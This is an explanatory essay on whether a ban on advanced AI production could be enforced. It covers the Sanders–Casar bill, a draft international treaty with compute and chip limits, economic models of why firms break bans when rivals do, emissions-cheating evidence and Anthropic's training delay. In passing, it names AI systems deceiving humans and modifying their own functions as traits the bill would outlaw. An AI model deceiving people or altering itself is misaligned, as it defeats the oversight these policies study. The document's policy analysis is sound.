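# Why firms keep using a banned technology when rivals do, and how a ban on AI production could be enforced

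## What a ban on AI production would forbid

A technology ban legally forbids making or using a particular technology. In the seventeenth century, authorities in several European cities banned the ribbon loom, a machine that wove many ribbons at once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the refrigerant gases that destroy the ozone layer, and separate conventions outlaw biological and chemical weapons. Since 2025, some researchers and legislators have proposed bans on the most advanced artificial intelligence. They most want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because they think humans could lose control of it.

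A firm that obeys a ban on a profitable technology may lose its customers to rivals that disobey and get away with it. How much this matters for AI depends partly on what the law forbids.

### Production, use and access

A *production ban* forbids making a technology. For AI, it might forbid training a model above a set size. It would apply to developers and the companies that rent computing power to them, a fairly small group at the frontier. Inspectors would look for the specialised chips used for training, the buildings that house them and the electricity they draw.

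A *use ban* is a rule against using a technology, whoever made it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software might therefore be lawful in a clinic that uses it for medical reasons. The rule applies to every employer in the Union, though hardly any of them have ever trained a model. To enforce it, an inspector would have to learn what software an office runs and what its managers do with the results, which counting chips would not reveal.

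An *access restriction* bars certain customers from a technology that others may lawfully have. Both governments and suppliers set such restrictions. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, while buyers in many other countries can own the same chips. Sellers are responsible for complying, so they must know who their customers are. An inspector would check customers' identities, shipping papers, and whether the goods are still where the buyer promised to keep them.

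### How developers make an advanced model

Building a model like those behind ChatGPT takes several steps, and a law can intervene at any of them.

AI production starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that TSMC needs. Aaron Scher works on AI treaties at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the chips' central component, though he called the figure speculative. If he is roughly right, a government could count every new chip by posting inspectors at a few factories.

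Developers install thousands of the chips in data centres. Chip models differ in speed, so analysts express a site's capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. One H100 draws about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so a site with 50,000 of them needs as much electricity as a fair-sized town. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

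The developer carries out a training run in the data centre. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The chips process huge amounts of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. Groups of chips process different data at the same time and must keep exchanging their adjustments, so training needs fast connections between them. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Legal thresholds often use it because more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

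Training produces a file that holds the model's trained parameters. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to the model. Others release an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A law can forbid people to publish or possess such a file, but copying it costs almost nothing, and inspectors can't find the copies by looking for a factory or power line.

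Deployment is the last stage, when the developer or a customer uses the finished model. Engineers call running a finished model *inference*. It uses the same kinds of chips as training, so an observer can't tell which of the two is under way just from seeing that a data centre is running. A law can require a licence before deployment, as many countries do for medicines.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

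Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on 3 September 2026. At that point they had released only a summary, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and it is still in committee. The full text is now on the federal government's publications site, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes from it at some length.

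The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, but the sponsors changed how they described it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, includes any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to that level. Their later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Under both versions, a system also counts if it is capable enough to disempower humanity. A system that only equals people could fall under the September 3 wording and outside the later one. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said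 it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals human reasoning.

A wider prohibition in the bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even if the system stays inside the company. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

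Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, objects that this would outlaw AI already in service. The sponsors' press release claims that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which nearly matches the first item on the list. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* predicts that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both can be right, since many chatbots run on less capable models. But the bill's wording, as Reason quotes it, would ban the leading developers' best systems. Because the bill uses the verb "possess", it would also apply to anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait.

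The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, had written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, says the pause would apply above 10^25 operations of training compute. Once the rules were in force, firms would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and could order a system off the internet. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

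Inspectors would have to do different work to enforce the pause and the permanent ban. The pause uses a compute threshold, and a developer can work out before training whether a planned run will cross it. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, such as exceed human performance in most domains or deceive people. Testers can establish whether a system has these abilities only once it exists, and if it has them, the firm has already broken the ban. The plans that firms would have to file would only partly solve this problem, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

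These rules would bind only people within reach of American law. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence. In the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, he spoke of a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

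### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Both would sit on its executive council and try to bring in nearly every other state. The halt could last for decades. It would end when researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and when other safeguards were in place.

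The draft centers on two limits on training compute. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs require neither. The upper limit is low enough that some released models exceed it several times over. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are still below the trigger that Landes reports for the American pause. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal.

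To make the limits enforceable, the draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect gamers or most small businesses. In his talk that August, Scher had put the limit at eight. An H100 running at half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations, while a data centre with 50,000 would get there in under six hours. The lower threshold of 10^22 operations is less secure, because sixteen chips would pass it in about a week. An owner within the chip limit could therefore carry out a run that legally needs approval outside a monitored facility.

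Limits on chips and training runs would not stay effective for long if research continued. According to the estimate used in the draft, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. To remain equally harmless, a group of 16 H100s today would have to shrink to about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to pose the same danger, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

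The draft therefore restricts research that would advance general AI capabilities or undermine the means of checking compliance. It allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It also relies on the number of people with the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, being small enough for governments to interview them. Scher has called checking compliance with research bans one of the plan's weak points.

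The draft would let people keep using existing models, which makes it much less disruptive than a ban on AI as such. This is workable only if no one has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when people run it, or one that can substantially automate AI development. If someone has, governments must control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive. That condition seems less likely to hold than it did in 2025. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A draft written now would probably have to cover deployment too.

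To support the production ban, export controls would restrict the access of states outside the agreement (*non-parties*) to AI chips and the machines that make them. The coalition could then impose sanctions and, if those failed, use more forceful means to disrupt a project.

### Leakage and the enforcement gap

Neither proposal assumes that everyone will comply. *Leakage* is banned production or use that continues in secret, moves to another jurisdiction or returns through smuggling. A developer might train a model in an undeclared data centre, move its work to a country that hasn't joined the ban, or buy chips through a middleman in a country where their sale is permitted.

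The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a rule forbids and what authorities detect and punish. Scher expects large data centres to be easy to find but is unsure about small ones. So the draft would clearly forbid a group of 20 chips in a rented warehouse, but authorities might be unlikely to find it. Leakage can grow even if authorities catch every violation, because a firm that moves its training to a country outside the agreement may be breaking no law there.

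Firms that obey a ban may lose their lead to competitors that don't. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. American and Chinese laboratories and their investors can make the same estimates, which raises the question of when a ban binds firms whose rivals may ignore it.

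## Why a firm breaks a ban when its rivals do

Gary Becker set out the best-known economic theory of law-breaking in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

For a firm under a ban, this gives a simple test. Let G be the extra profit the firm would make by violating, p the probability that the authorities punish it, and F the size of the punishment. The *expected penalty* is p × F, and a firm that cares only about money complies when

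G < p × F

For instance, a firm that would gain 300 from breaking the ban and faces a fine of 1,000 complies if it thinks p, the chance of punishment, is above 30%. The *detection probability*, the chance that someone discovers a given violation within a stated period, is usually higher than p because authorities don't punish every violation they find. The examples below assume that they do, which makes the two probabilities equal.

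In this test, doubling the fine deters a firm as much as doubling the probability of punishment. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly think offenders respond more to the probability.

The test doesn't include rivals, so their conduct can affect whether a firm obeys only by changing the gain from breaking the ban, the chance of punishment or how much the punishment hurts. In a simple market, the gain falls when rivals cheat, though most people would probably guess that it rises.

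### When obeying means closing

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm pays a fixed cost of 300 a year to stay in business. A unit costs 40 to make lawfully and 25 with a banned technology. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, a setup economists call a Cournot duopoly. Each firm's output is then (100 − twice its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) ÷ 3.

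If both comply, each makes 20 units and the price is 60. Each earns 20 on every unit, or 400 in all, and has 100 left after the fixed cost. The same steps give the other results:

| | Price | Firm A: units, profit | Firm B: units, profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 60 | 20, 100 | 20, 100 |
| Only A violates | 55 | 30, 600 | 15, −75 |
| Both violate | 50 | 25, 325 | 25, 325 |

A firm gains 500 by violating the ban if its rival complies (600 instead of 100) and 400 if its rival also violates it (325 instead of a loss of 75). The second gain is smaller because the rival's extra output lowers the price, and a saving on each unit is worth less to a firm that sells fewer units.

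So if the fine is a fixed sum, a firm has less reason to cheat when its rival cheats. With an expected fine of 450, a firm would break the ban if its rival complied, but not if its rival broke it too. The usual claim that firms break a ban because their rivals do therefore depends on a further premise.

The missing premise is that a firm can't survive if it complies while its rival violates the ban. It loses 75 a year, so its owners would do better to close and earn nothing. A firm that is about to close has little to lose from a fine.

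Suppose the authorities catch 90% of violators and take everything a caught firm has earned, but no more. Against an honest rival, a violator keeps its 600 one time in ten, an average of 60. Complying earns 100, so the firm complies. Against a dishonest rival, a violator keeps 325 one time in ten, an average of 32.5, while complying means closing and earning 0, so the firm violates. Better detection barely helps in this case, because even if the authorities caught 99% of violators, the firm could expect 3.25 from cheating and 0 from complying.

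The fixed cost is a large part of why firms break the ban in this example. Without it, an honest firm facing a violator earns 225 and stays open, while a violator facing another violator can expect only 62.5, so with 90% detection each firm would comply whatever the other did. A ban is therefore most fragile in an industry where firms must spend heavily just to stay in business, and AI development is such an industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

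A penalty that goes beyond the firm's own wealth can restore deterrence. In the example, the owners would close the firm instead of cheating if they risked not only losing it but also a personal punishment that they would pay just over 36 to avoid. Prison is the obvious choice, and the Sanders and Casar bill provides for it.

In this simplified example, the two firms know each other's costs, sell identical goods and look only one year ahead. Punishment comes after the year's sales, and neither firm is restrained by reputation or conscience. The example also assumes that an honest firm whose rival cheats stays in the market until the year ends. If it closed at once, the cheat would have the market to itself and earn about 1,106. A one-in-ten chance of keeping that is worth 111 on average, more than the 100 from complying, so the authorities would have to catch about 91% of violators to deter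 even the first violation. The chance to drive a rival out therefore makes the first violation more tempting, too.

### When there are too many violators to punish

Rivals can also protect one another from conviction when many of them break the ban. Becker measured the probability of conviction as the number of convictions divided by the number of offences. To hold that ratio steady while offences rise, the police and courts must convict more people, which costs more. If an agency's budget stays the same, a smaller share of offences will lead to conviction.

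Imagine ten firms under a ban. Each would gain 300 a year by violating it, the fine is 1,000, and the agency has the staff to punish two firms a year, which it picks at random from the violators. If one or two firms violate the ban, punishment is certain. If four do, each has a one-in-two chance of being punished, so the expected fine is 500. With six violators the expected fine is 333, still more than the gain. With seven it drops to 286, and violating pays. If all ten violate the ban, the expected fine is 200, and each firm comes out 100 ahead on average.

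Full compliance and full violation are therefore both stable. A firm that violates the ban when everyone else complies loses 700, and a firm that complies when everyone else violates gives up 100 a year. The law, the fine and the agency's staff are the same in both cases, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the others to do. The tipping point is between five and six violators, since a firm does better to comply if five others are violating but better to violate if six are.

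Firms need not compete for this to happen. The ten could sell different products in different towns, as long as they share an agency.

The agency could eliminate the bad outcome by building the capacity to punish four firms a year. Each firm would then expect to pay 400 even if all ten violated. Once firms understood this, the agency would seldom use the extra capacity, so its funding might be hard to defend. The agency could also manage with the two punishments it has by publishing a ranked list of the firms and promising to punish the violators nearest the top. The first two firms would comply because they would be certain to be punished if they violated. The third and fourth would then be next in line and comply too, and so on down to the tenth. This works only if the agency can tell which firms are violating, which an AI inspectorate might not always be able to do.

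The number of firms also matters. In an industry of six, the expected fine would never fall below 333, and the firms could not all keep violating the ban. A production ban aimed at a few frontier developers has this advantage over a use ban that covers every employer on a continent. The production ban would lose some of that advantage if it also covered anyone with more than 16 advanced chips.

### Evidence from the car industry

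These examples show what could happen. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied whether competition pushes real firms to break the law, using the emissions tests that cars in New York State must pass.

Private garages carry out the tests under a state licence. The state sets the fee, which at the time was about $27 in the New York metropolitan area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price but can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. A garage has good reason to keep a driver happy, because servicing and repairs bring in far more than the test. The upkeep of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back to the same garage the next year.

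Bennett and colleagues obtained the records of 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. For each station, they counted the competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this small increase amounts to roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

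Two findings suggest that stations near rivals were lenient to keep customers, rather than because of some other feature of crowded streets, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and having other stations nearby did not make them more lenient. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch garages.

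A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that take a lot of driving to set again. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which made the trick harder. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars but made almost no difference for the newer ones. Older cars fail more often, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a modest tightening of the test seems to have removed most of competition's effect on the results. If that carries over to AI, governments could focus on making violations hard to hide rather than on reducing rivalry between developers.

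New garages responded to competition more than established ones did. A new garage with no competitors nearby was stricter than an established one, but each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.22 percentage points more than it raised an established garage's. Four in ten new garages closed within a year of opening, so they may have responded more because they had little to lose. Another reason, according to Bennett and colleagues, is that a new garage can't win customers with a low opening price when the state sets the fee.

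The state did supervise the garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and inspected every station at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, fewer than 2% of the stations.

The study infers cheating from pass rates, and it measures how many rivals a garage had, not whether those rivals cheated. So it is good evidence that competition encourages violations, but only indirect evidence that one firm's violation leads to another's.

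When investigators exposed Volkswagen in 2015 for rigging the emissions of 11 million vehicles, Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra of Northwestern University already had roadside sensor readings of the nitrogen oxides from 288,350 vehicles that passed between 2000 and 2012. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) summarises their study of European cars. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Stiffer competition went with more misconduct, but the strictness of the emissions limit mattered almost twice as much as both kinds of competition together. For every 1% by which the European Union tightened the limit, the probability of misconduct rose by 1.72%.

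A tighter limit costs more to meet, so a firm gains more by cheating, while the expected penalty stays the same if the fine and the chance of detection don't change. Carmakers did meet the limits on expensive cars, whose margins covered the cost, and on low-powered ones, whose buyers cared less about acceleration. Hu and Chopra estimated that the European Union's doubling of the permitted level after the scandal would reduce misconduct by 9 to 11% in the short term. Their measure of misconduct is indirect, because European limits applied to laboratory tests in those years and a car that polluted heavily on the road had not necessarily broken the law.

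An AI ban would probably tighten too, because the limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would have to fall as algorithms improved. Each reduction would forbid something more valuable to developers than the last one did. Chopra thinks there is "no point" in tightening standards without better monitoring, and by his figures, doing so could increase cheating.

### Does competition make firms dishonest?

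In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argues that competition spreads conduct that people blame on greed. He assumes that owners would like to behave well and will pay something to do so, as they would for anything else they value. If one manufacturer hires children because they are cheaper, it can cut its prices. Its competitors then earn less and have less to spend on behaving well. If competition is fierce enough, they must hire children too or go out of business.

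In the two-firm example, an owner with a conscience gives up 500 by complying when the rival complies, but only 400 when the rival cheats. Even so, the owner might well comply only when the rival does, because the firm then still makes 100 a year, whereas complying while the rival cheats means running at a loss.

Shleifer doubts that the usual remedies can stop this. Consumers may disapprove of child labour, but most want cheap shoes and don't ask who made them. Public campaigns can work on a company like Nike, whose brand earns it higher profits than its competitors, but not on a subcontractor without such profits. He expects governments to fail too when they fight cost-cutting competition, especially where they have little power to enforce the rules. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical behaviour. That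 would be little help to anyone trying to stop a technology in the next few years. He also argues from examples and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

The view that competition encourages good conduct is just as old. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole recall that Montesquieu and Hume thought commerce built trust between strangers. There are also several reasons to think competition can support a ban.

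A cheat's competitors have a motive to turn it in. In the two-firm market, the honest firm earns 100 if its rival complies and loses 75 if it doesn't, so it should be willing to pay up to 175 a year to have the ban enforced. Bennett and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit from monitoring their competitors where the government does not. A frontier AI developer might be good at this, since it knows what a training run looks like and hires people who used to work for its rivals. But the motive weakens as cheating spreads. When both firms violate the ban, each earns 325, more than three times what it earns when both comply, so neither wants to be inspected. Shleifer makes a similar point about bribery: when a firm bribes an official to let it off its taxes, both gain and neither has a reason to report it, but a firm has good reason to complain if the official demands money for a permit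 it is already entitled to.

A firm can also benefit from a reputation for obeying the law, if its customers can see what it does and care about it. Drivers can't measure the nitrogen oxides their cars emit, which is partly why carmakers could cheat on emissions. The New York drivers could see whether they had passed, and took their business to the garages most likely to break the law. Customers of an AI company might do the same if the banned model did better work.

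There is also evidence that competition does not always increase corruption. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Alberto Ades and Rafael Di Tella (1999) that associates concentrated markets with more corruption. A likely reason is that a protected company makes large profits and officials can demand a share. This differs from the garages' corruption because the official gains from it and the customer gets nothing. Competition seems to encourage violations when breaking the rule makes a product cheaper or more attractive, and a prohibited AI model would presumably be both.

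### A race with a disaster at the end

In the two-firm market, both firms earn more when both violate the ban than when both comply. The public bears whatever harm the ban was meant to prevent, so the firms would be happy to see the ban ignored. AI developers may be in a different position, because many of their leaders think a failure could be catastrophic for everyone, including themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that developers must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive.

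*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

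A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth s × e to it. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in n. The teams stop cutting corners when the benefit and the cost are equal:

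s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, they take complete precautions.

When μ is 1, two teams that are complete enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. The risk also falls as μ rises, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

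If the two enemies learn how capable they are, the risk rises from one-half to two-thirds. When every team knows every other's capability, the leader is only as reckless as it must be to stay in front, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. Anyone designing inspections would want to tell each party whether the others are keeping within the limits, but on this model it would be wise not to tell them how close the others are to winning.

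In the model, a ban could reduce risk by removing teams from the race. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, where more teams can mean less risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The model doesn't include laws or penalties, and the numbers above illustrate its formula rather than estimate anything about real companies. Its result about enmity may be the most useful for enforcement, because developers who fear a disaster more than they fear each other have a reason to want inspectors, including in their own data centres.

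### Anthropic's delay

Firms sometimes hold back without a ban. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the decision, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. No law required the delay, and no competitor had promised to wait. OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year, but Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced it to.

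At first sight this contradicts the idea that rivalry leaves no room for restraint, but how much it counts for depends on how far the delay set the firm back. Amodei called the setback very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this figure was slightly too low. Both assessments may be right, because a product might reach customers weeks late while the research behind it loses hardly any time.

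Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If the company kept doing this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

The delay also benefited Anthropic itself. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the product without paying to train it, so better security protects Anthropic's investment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month to improve security, and had warned them that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce revenue.

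Amodei also argues that a company can gain by being seen to act responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. Those firms, he writes, then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. This is the reputation argument applied to engineers instead of customers. Engineers are probably better judges, because they can see more of what a company does.

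Investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the rise does not show that they were rewarding caution. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged many funds to buy it.

The same critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay took place, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised the same question under StanislavKrym's (2026) post of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Tech Trenches itself thinks Anthropic probably did delay something, because a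 company can be taken to court over a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which makes them better able than the public to check. Still, a delay that can't be verified gives rivals little basis for deciding whether to slow down too. Anthropic itself said in June that for a pause to hold, the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

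In the delay, a rich company made a modest sacrifice for a limited time, partly out of self-interest. Shleifer's theory allows for that, since he expects the firms with the most to spare to spend the most on good conduct. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by thezvi's account. The delay did not threaten its survival, but a long halt might. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If the company believes that, a ban on such work, like the "skinny bill" Casar has talked about, would put it in the position of the honest firm in the two-firm market whenever it suspected a competitor of secretly continuing.

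Some people at Anthropic may also think it would be wrong to stop alone. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrated the reasoning with made-up figures. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology and 60% when someone else does, it will conclude that dropping out makes the world less safe. Any developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals can use this argument, and several could use it at once. The argument stops working only if the others have to stop too.

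Amodei's own proposals follow this pattern. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but wrote that common limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry and then between governments. By November he was asking for legislation, with binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lifland thinks even binding rules would fall short if they applied only in the United States, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

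## How production across the border undoes a ban

A law that binds every American AI developer leaves Chinese developers free to continue. Governments and guilds have often faced this problem when banning other technologies, and events have tended to follow a similar course. One place bans a technique, and producers next door adopt it and take customers from the local firms by undercutting them. Some of the local firms start using the technique anyway, and others copy them. Eventually, enforcing the ban would ruin much of the local industry, so the authorities ignore the violations or legalise the technique.

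In the 1790s, competition from a nearby county ended some English cloth workers' resistance to a labour-saving machine. The gig mill finished woollen cloth with much less labour than shearers needed to do it by hand. In the west of England, shearers limited its use for nearly two decades through lawsuits, strikes and violence. Gloucester's shearers already used it on fine cloth and were less inclined to violence, so in 1794 mill owners there became the first to use it on rough cloth too. The shearers of Wiltshire and Somerset then lost so much business to Gloucester's cheaper mills that they stopped resisting.

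Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) retell this episode in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* to support a theory of when such bans collapse. A firm under a ban weighs its gain against the expected penalty. In their theory, the people who impose the ban also make a calculation, and competition from other places can change its result.

### The two-city model

The model has two identical cities, East and West, each surrounded by farmland. Each city has many industries, and the firms in an industry make competing varieties of one product, such as ribbons in different colours. All firms start with an old technology that only skilled artisans can operate. A new technology produces more per worker, and unskilled people from the farms can run it, but a firm has to pay a fixed cost to adopt it. The new technology would lower the artisans' wages, so those in each industry can form a guild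 with the power to forbid it throughout their city.

When competition is weak, firms are small and charge high mark-ups. As competition strengthens, customers switch more readily between varieties, mark-ups fall, and a firm has to sell more to break even. A larger firm can spread the cost of the new technology over more goods, so it has more reason to adopt it.

The cities pass two thresholds as this happens. Before the first, no firm could recover the cost of the new technology, so the artisans don't need a guild to block it. At the first, a single firm could recover the cost by taking customers from its competitors, so the artisans form a guild and impose a ban. The ban therefore appears just when a firm would profit from breaking it. At the second, if all the city's firms in that industry adopted the technology together, they would earn enough to make up the artisans' lost wages, so the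 guild disbands.

A city's own growth can take it past the first threshold but never the second. Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on each product, whatever technology its makers use. One firm can grow by taking customers from others in its city, but they can't all do this at once. The industry as a whole can sell more only by winning customers from the other city, which requires trade between the two.

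A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the households of a city spend 1,000 a year on ribbons, split equally among ten identical firms. Each firm sells 100 a year and has a fifth of that, 20, left after paying for labour and materials, which just covers its overheads. A new loom adds 5 a year to a firm's overheads. If every firm adopted it, the city's artisans would lose a total of 50 a year.

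If only one firm adopts the loom and its sales rise from 100 to 150, it has 30 left to pay overheads of 25, so it makes a profit of 5. If all ten adopt it, competition forces them to pass on the savings in lower prices, and households still spend 1,000 in total. The firms then have 200 left to pay combined overheads of 250, so they can't compensate anyone. A city twice the size would have more firms, but they still couldn't cover their overheads.

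Suppose a road opens to the other city, which still uses the old loom. If the ten firms win enough customers there to sell 1,500 a year, they have 300 left, enough to pay their 250 of overheads and give the artisans the missing 50. If they sell more than 1,500, they can buy out the guild and still make a profit.

Their extra sales come at the expense of firms in the other city. If that city also adopts the loom and wins its customers back, each city sells 1,000 again, which is enough to support only eight of its ten firms. A city that then restored its ban alone would lose business to the other.

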